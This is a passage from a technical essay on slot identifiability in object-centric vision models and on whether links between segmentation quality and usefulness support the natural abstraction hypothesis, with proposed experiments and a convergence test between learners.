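in every scene, where $h_k$ is a smooth function with a smooth inverse. Because $h_k$ depends only on $z_k$, the slot contains nothing about other objects, and because $h_k$ has an inverse, nothing about its own object is missing. The format is free: a slot may store position plus size and position minus size instead of the two properties themselves.

| Constructed case | FG-ARI | Readout of one slot | Readout of all slots | Slots identified? |
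|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots omit colour | 1 | Colour at chance | Colour at chance | No |
| Complete slots, striped masks | About 0 | Can be perfect | Can be perfect | Yes |
| Sums and differences | 1, if the decoder sees all slots | Poor | Can be perfect | No |

Brady and colleagues prove that a model will identify the slots under certain conditions. One condition is that every pixel depends on at most one object, which they call compositionality. The other, irreducibility, says that the parts of an object share information. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are any two parts that together make up an object, then

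$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1 \cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}$$

where $J_S$ records how the pixels in $S$ change when the true properties change, and its rank is the number of independent quantities needed to draw them. For example, drawing the left half of a ball takes its position, size and colour. The right half takes the same three numbers, so the whole ball needs three and not six. Two unrelated balls do need six, which is why they count as two objects.

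The theorem guarantees that a model identifies the slots if the images meet both conditions, the model's encoder loses no information, and each pixel the model draws depends on at most one of its slots. The objects don't have to be statistically independent, so cups may usually appear on tables. The proof relies on the limited capacity of the slots. Suppose a cube and a ball have three properties each, and the model has two slots of three numbers each. A slot that drew half of the cube and half of the ball would need six numbers but has only three, so the model can redraw the scene only by giving each object its own slot.

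### Where the step from masks to slots breaks down

The proof also shows when good masks are evidence of good slots. It first shows that each slot draws the pixels of exactly one object, which is perfect segmentation. It then concludes that the slot holds information about that object alone, but this follows only if every number in the slot affects the picture. A slot with spare capacity can also store information about other objects. If the decoder ignores that information, the masks remain perfect.

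Slots in real models usually have more capacity than they need to represent one object. Brady and colleagues tested MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler additive autoencoder on images of two to four flat shapes. Each shape had five properties, but each slot had 16 numbers. They measured separation with a slot identifiability score, which is how well trained readouts can predict the properties of a slot's own object from that slot, minus how well they can predict those of another object. A slot that scores 0.95 for its own object and 0.30 for another gets 0.65.

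In all three models, slots contained some information about other objects, even when they described their own object well. Brady and colleagues suggest that the decoder doesn't use this information, which would explain why such models can still segment accurately. But a readout or an agent might use it. For example, an agent could learn to rely on traces of a neighbouring object and fail when that neighbour is absent.

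The identifiability score generally rose as two other measures fell. One is reconstruction error. The other, compositional contrast, measures how far the model is from drawing each pixel with a single slot:

$$C = \sum_{n}\sum_{k<j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat{f}_n}{\partial \hat{z}_k} \right\rVert \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat{f}_n}{\partial \hat{z}_j} \right\rVert$$

Each term multiplies the influence of two slots on pixel $n$, so the sum is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one slot. None of the three models is trained to reduce this sum, but it fell during training in all of them. This fits the view that successful training causes both good masks and separated slots. Developers can also use the sum as a second score that needs no true masks, although it takes a lot of computation for large models.

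The experiments compare the identifiability score with these two measures but not with FG-ARI, so they don't show how closely mask quality correlates with separation in practice. Adding FG-ARI would be straightforward, because synthetic images come with true masks.

The theory also leaves out much of what makes photographs difficult. It assumes that each pixel belongs to one object, which fails for reflections, translucent objects and the borders where one object hides part of another. The theorem also requires the model's slots to be exactly as large as the true ones. *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) instead obtains a guarantee by assuming that the slots follow a mixture of simple distributions. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) extends the result by giving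 conditions under which an autoencoder also represents new combinations of objects correctly.

Even identified slots may be hard to use, because $h_k$ can be so complicated that a small readout can't extract the information. Slot identifiability therefore describes what information the slots contain and how it is separated, but not how easy it is to extract.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

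The three explanations make different predictions if researchers supply the masks themselves instead of letting the model learn them:

1. Take the true masks and damage them in small steps, separately by merging objects, splitting them and extending masks into the background.
2. Average the features of one frozen, pretrained encoder within each mask to get one vector per object. The damage then can't affect the training of the encoder.
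3. Separately, train several encoders with the true masks for different lengths of time, so that training success varies while the masks stay the same.
4. Test every set of vectors with several readouts and pooling layers, on more than one task.

| Explanation | Damaged masks, same encoder | True masks, less training | Different readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks cause usefulness | Usefulness falls | Little change | Ranking stays the same |
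| Training success causes both | Little change | Usefulness falls | Ranking stays the same |
| The readout decides | Falls with some readouts only | Falls with some readouts only | Ranking changes |

The OCCAM experiments already cover part of the first column. They show that masks can affect how useful representations are when the masks control what the encoder sees, but the experiments didn't separate the effects of merging, splitting and including background.

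The type of damage to a mask should matter, because different tasks depend on different properties of the mask. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* gives the example of SlotMIM, which assigns every image patch to one of 512 prototypes shared by all images. Two dogs in one picture tend to get the same prototype and therefore share one representation. SlotMIM is also weak at recognising a particular object again and at telling apart objects of the same kind, the tasks this merging should harm. It might do much better on a task that only requires detecting whether the picture contains a dog.

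The experimenters should keep the vector size fixed throughout the test, then repeat the test with smaller vectors. If usefulness depends on information about neighbouring objects that the decoder ignores, shrinking the vectors will change the results even when the masks stay the same.

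## What would a link between segmentation and usefulness show about natural abstractions?

If better segmentation made slots more useful, that would show that objects are a good way to divide the scenes in these studies. It would be only weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, whose central claim is that different learners arrive at the same concepts. A usefulness score measures a single learner, so it can't show whether two learners have the same concepts.

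### What the hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He describes abstraction as summarising whatever information about one part of the world matters far away from it. For example, the T-shaped block in PushT covers many pixels, but a planner needs only its shape, position and angle to predict where a push will send it.

Wentworth claims that we can divide the world into parts that have such compact summaries, that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of learners converge on approximately the same ones. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, since a scene could permit several equally compact summaries and each learner could settle on a different one.

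He doesn't expect every learner to form every natural abstraction. In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he says a prehistoric tribe near the equator would probably never use the concept of snow. A slot model that fails to find objects therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis. He does claim that the possible abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have only slightly different concepts of it.

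Another contributor to that discussion separates a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis" and accepts only the weaker one, citing competing schools within the same science. Studies that correlate mask quality with task performance bear directly on whether abstractions are useful, but testing whether they are unique requires comparing different learners.

### When two learners must agree

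Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state exact conditions under which one learner's concepts can be translated into another's. A latent is a variable that a learner uses to explain its observations, such as the colour of an object behind the values of its pixels. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it satisfies mediation,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda),$$

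and redundancy,

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon.$$

Mediation means that once we know $\Lambda$, one observation gives no further information about the other. $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing $X_1$. Redundancy therefore means that either observation alone determines $\Lambda$ exactly if $\epsilon = 0$, and nearly determines it if $\epsilon$ is small.

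Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bike, whose colour is visible in any of many small patches. For a case that meets both conditions exactly, suppose a cube is red or blue with equal probability, and we see two patches of it, each with its own random brightness.

| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The cube's colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and the brightness of patch 1 | Yes | No, because patch 2 doesn't show the brightness of patch 1 |
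| A constant | No, because the patches still share a colour | Yes |

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the patches, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that every latent Bob could use determines Alice's if and only if Alice's is natural. Anything that each patch reveals on its own must be in any latent that makes the patches independent, so Bob's latent must contain the colour. Conversely, Bob could use either patch as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. For both choices to determine Alice's latent, hers must be recoverable from each patch alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

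The result still holds approximately when the two conditions are only approximately met. If glare hides the colour in each patch 2% of the time, each patch leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the colour. By Wentworth and Lorell's bound, Bob's latent then leaves at most 0.04 bits of uncertainty, out of the 1 bit needed to specify the colour.

The theorem has no such tolerance for learners whose predictions agree only approximately, according to a reply in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*. Trained slot models don't make identical predictions. On textured objects, for instance, MONet reproduced the textures and Slot Attention blurred them. So the theorem, as it stands, doesn't apply to these models.

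### Are objects natural latents?

An informal essay, also called *Natural Latents*, argues that rigid objects fit the conditions well. If we know the shape of a wooden chair, we can tell roughly where the whole chair is and how it is oriented from any part of it, and the small vibrations of the parts are roughly independent. The chair's shape is a natural latent over time, because we can see it at any moment.

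In a single image, colour fits the conditions better than an object's other properties. A patch from the middle of a cube's face may not show the cube's size or where its edges are. If it doesn't, redundancy fails for size and for the outline that a segmentation score measures. The problem also arises outside images. A reply under the essay concedes that nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom, and that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts.

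Larger observations help because each one can show the whole object, as when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two frames of a video instead of two patches. Whether an object counts as a natural latent therefore depends on how we divide the data into observations.

### From usefulness to convergence

An argument that connects the slot studies to the hypothesis could run as follows:

1. If objects are natural abstractions, learners that recover them should do better on many tasks.
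2. In some studies, models that separate objects better do perform better.
3. So the hypothesis gains support.

This argument is our own reconstruction. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss slot models, and we use the slot studies for their measurements, not for any claim about natural abstractions.

How strongly a link between segmentation quality and usefulness supports the hypothesis depends on how likely that link would be if the hypothesis were false. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 50% chance and expects a link with probability 0.9 if it is true. If they expect a link with probability 0.3 if it is false, finding one raises their confidence to $0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75\%$. If they expect a link with probability 0.8 even if it is false, finding one raises it only to about 53%.

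Step 1 is plausible but unproven. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. They therefore expect a system to represent natural latents if it predicts some observations from others and has limited capacity to pass information along. This is an intuition about prediction. A task may depend on something else, or an agent may be unable to use the information in the form the slots store it.

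Step 2 holds for reading object properties from synthetic images and for planning on PushT, but not reliably for reinforcement learning or question answering. Even where it holds, there are reasons to expect a link between segmentation and usefulness without convergence.

### What the designers supply

Convergence would be the strongest evidence for natural abstractions if learners found objects without being designed to divide the image. Slot models are designed to divide it, because their slots compete, a mechanism Locatello and colleagues built into Slot Attention, and because the designer chooses the number of slots. When two slot models agree, it is partly because their designers had the same aim.

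*Inverted-Attention Transformers can Learn Object Representations* examines how much of this design is necessary by identifying the minimal changes that let a standard transformer match specialised Slot Attention models. If fewer changes are needed, we can credit less of the image's division to the designer. But inverted attention makes the slots compete for locations, and this competition is the part of the design most directly responsible for dividing the image.

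Several newer slot models, such as DINOSAUR and SPOT, also share DINO's features, so any agreement between them may come from those features.

Designers choose the scenes and tasks as well. The program behind CLEVR selects a set of objects and then draws the image from them, so we should expect those objects to summarise the image compactly. In a similar example from the essay on natural latents, Alice draws random green and purple lines, and Bob copies only the green ones and adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent between the two pictures, although their arrangement is arbitrary.

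A model that recovers the objects in CLEVR has found structure that people built into the dataset. This is evidence that the model can find such structure, but not that the physical world contains it. The readouts and questions test the model on the same list of objects, which makes a link between segmentation quality and usefulness likely whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

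### Useful to each, but not shared

Two learners can be equally useful and still store different information. Suppose objects vary independently in colour, shape and size, with two equally common values for each. One learner stores colour and shape, and the other stores shape and size. A readout from either learner gets two of the three properties right and guesses the third, so both score about 83% on average. But the second learner's latent doesn't determine colour, which is 1 of the 2 bits the first learner stores.

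Human navigation may be a real example. A comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island while sailing between two others and track its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above. Both systems are useful for finding islands, but people trained in one struggled to understand the other.

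The reverse also occurs. On Object Interaction, readouts from SLATE and the larger Slot Attention were about equally accurate, but only SLATE's agent usually succeeded. Representations with similar information can therefore differ greatly in usefulness because of their format. The definition of a natural latent does not depend on format, and the essay treats variables with the same information as the same latent. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but computing it might be very hard.

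### Learners that succeed without slots

DINO-WM and LeWM planned well without slots, and readouts recovered some object properties from the VAEs. These results count against the claim that a learner needs one vector per object to be useful. They don't refute the broader hypothesis, because a learner can encode an abstraction without giving it a vector of its own. For example, a linear readout could recover the block's angle fairly accurately from LeWM's single vector, which has no part reserved for the block.

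Success alone doesn't show that such a learner has encoded objects, because it may rely on something merely correlated with them. The hypothesis also becomes almost impossible to refute if someone counts the success of slot models in its favour but never counts success without slots against it.

A better test is to look for object properties inside learners without slots, because the readouts might do no better than a constant answer. If several of these learners encoded the same objects, that would support convergence more strongly than agreement among slot models, because learners without slots aren't designed to divide the scene by object.

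### How a defender could reply

The design of a slot model doesn't determine where its regions begin and end. Slot Attention, for example, divided images into stripes in one training run. When a model separates objects without labels, something in the images must have favoured that division. MONet provides more direct evidence, since it reconstructed scenes best when its masks matched the scenes' real elements. A useful division found without labels is therefore evidence about the scene, though it supports the claim that scenes have compact summaries more than the claim that learners of every kind will find them.

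The essay on natural latents also offers an answer to the worry about circularity. A concept such as "dog" seems to depend on the properties of dogs, but deciding which animals are dogs already requires the concept. Clustering algorithms are circular in the same way, but in practice they usually settle on one of a fairly small number of solutions. Slot Attention resembles k-means clustering, so it might do the same. If separately trained slot models settled on the same few divisions, this would fit the claim that natural abstractions are discrete.

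The theorem of Brady and colleagues goes further and implies a form of agreement. If two models both identify an object's true slot $z$, their own slots are $\hat{z}^A = h^A(z)$ and $\hat{z}^B = h^B(z)$, where both functions have inverses. Then

$$\hat{z}^A = h^A\big((h^B)^{-1}(\hat{z}^B)\big),$$

so each model's slot determines the other's. But the theorem requires models in which each pixel depends on at most one slot, so it proves convergence only for learners whose drawings already keep the slots apart.

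The speed at which people learn words is another argument for natural abstractions. A one-megabyte image contains about 8 million bits, so according to the essay, learning an arbitrary rule for "contains a dog" would take about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ labelled examples. People usually need one to five. The essay concludes that people do nearly all the learning before they hear the word, by noticing patterns that other people also notice. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but their brains are also very similar, so it doesn't show that a different kind of learner would form the same concepts.

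The argument suggests a way to test whether slots match human concepts. *Neural Slot Interpreters* (2024) points out that learned slots aren't grounded in such concepts, so a slot for "apple" could refer to the fruit, the company or any round artefact. Accurate masks don't resolve this ambiguity. If slots already matched human concepts, a few labelled examples should be enough to attach the right word to each kind of slot.

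### A test that compares learners directly

Wentworth and Lorell's own evidence for convergence between AI systems comes from comparing or combining networks, not from usefulness scores. They cite successes in merging separate networks and a comparison of representations by Huh and colleagues (2024). A similar test for objects could work as follows:

1. Film everyday things on a table as people push, lift and drop them, using two cameras on different sides.
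2. Train learners with different architectures and no shared encoder, such as a slot model, a VAE and a network that fills in hidden patches. Limit all of them to the same small amount of information.
3. Show one learner the view from camera 1 and another the view from camera 2. Measure how well the second learner's representation predicts the first's.
4. Measure usefulness on tasks that don't refer to a list of objects, such as predicting what a camera will show after a push at a given point.
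5. Use object masks only at the end, to check whether the shared information is about objects.

The cameras fix the observations in advance, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners agree on how to divide the data. Suppose two patches have almost the same brightness because they share a light source, and their values are normally distributed with equal variance. The light level can then be estimated fairly well from either patch. If we instead describe the same data by the sum and the difference of the two values, these are independent, so the redundancy is gone. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that space favours the description by patches, since eyes and cameras record separate places rather than sums over distant ones.

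The learners need different views because otherwise agreement could be trivial. A learner that copied its image could predict any other learner's representation of that image, given a powerful enough translator.

To measure agreement, let $\Lambda^A_1$ be learner A's representation of view 1 and $\Lambda^B_2$ learner B's representation of view 2. If both take discrete values, we can use

$$D(A \mid B) = \frac{H(\Lambda^A_1 \mid \Lambda^B_2)}{H(\Lambda^A_1)},$$

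which is 0 if B's representation determines A's and 1 if it gives no information about it. In the earlier example of colour, shape and size, it is 0.5 if both views show all three properties. The measure has to be computed in both directions. A learner that stores colour and shape can predict one that stores only colour, but not the other way round.

Entropy is hard to estimate for long vectors of real numbers, so a practical substitute is to train a network to translate B's representation into A's and report its $R^2$ on new scenes. Comparing small and large networks would show whether the translation is easy, not just possible. Untrained copies of the learners would provide a baseline, because even random features of the same scene can be correlated.

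| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the slot models agree with one another | The agreement probably comes from their design |
| All learners agree, and they share information about objects | Convergence on objects |
| All learners agree, but mostly on something else, such as lighting | Convergence, but not on the objects people would list |
| All learners are useful, but they agree little | Useful abstractions that aren't unique |

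This test could include segmentation by comparing slot models whose masks range from poor to good. If the models with better masks also agreed more closely with learners without slots, mask quality would be evidence about convergence, whether or not it predicted performance on any particular task.
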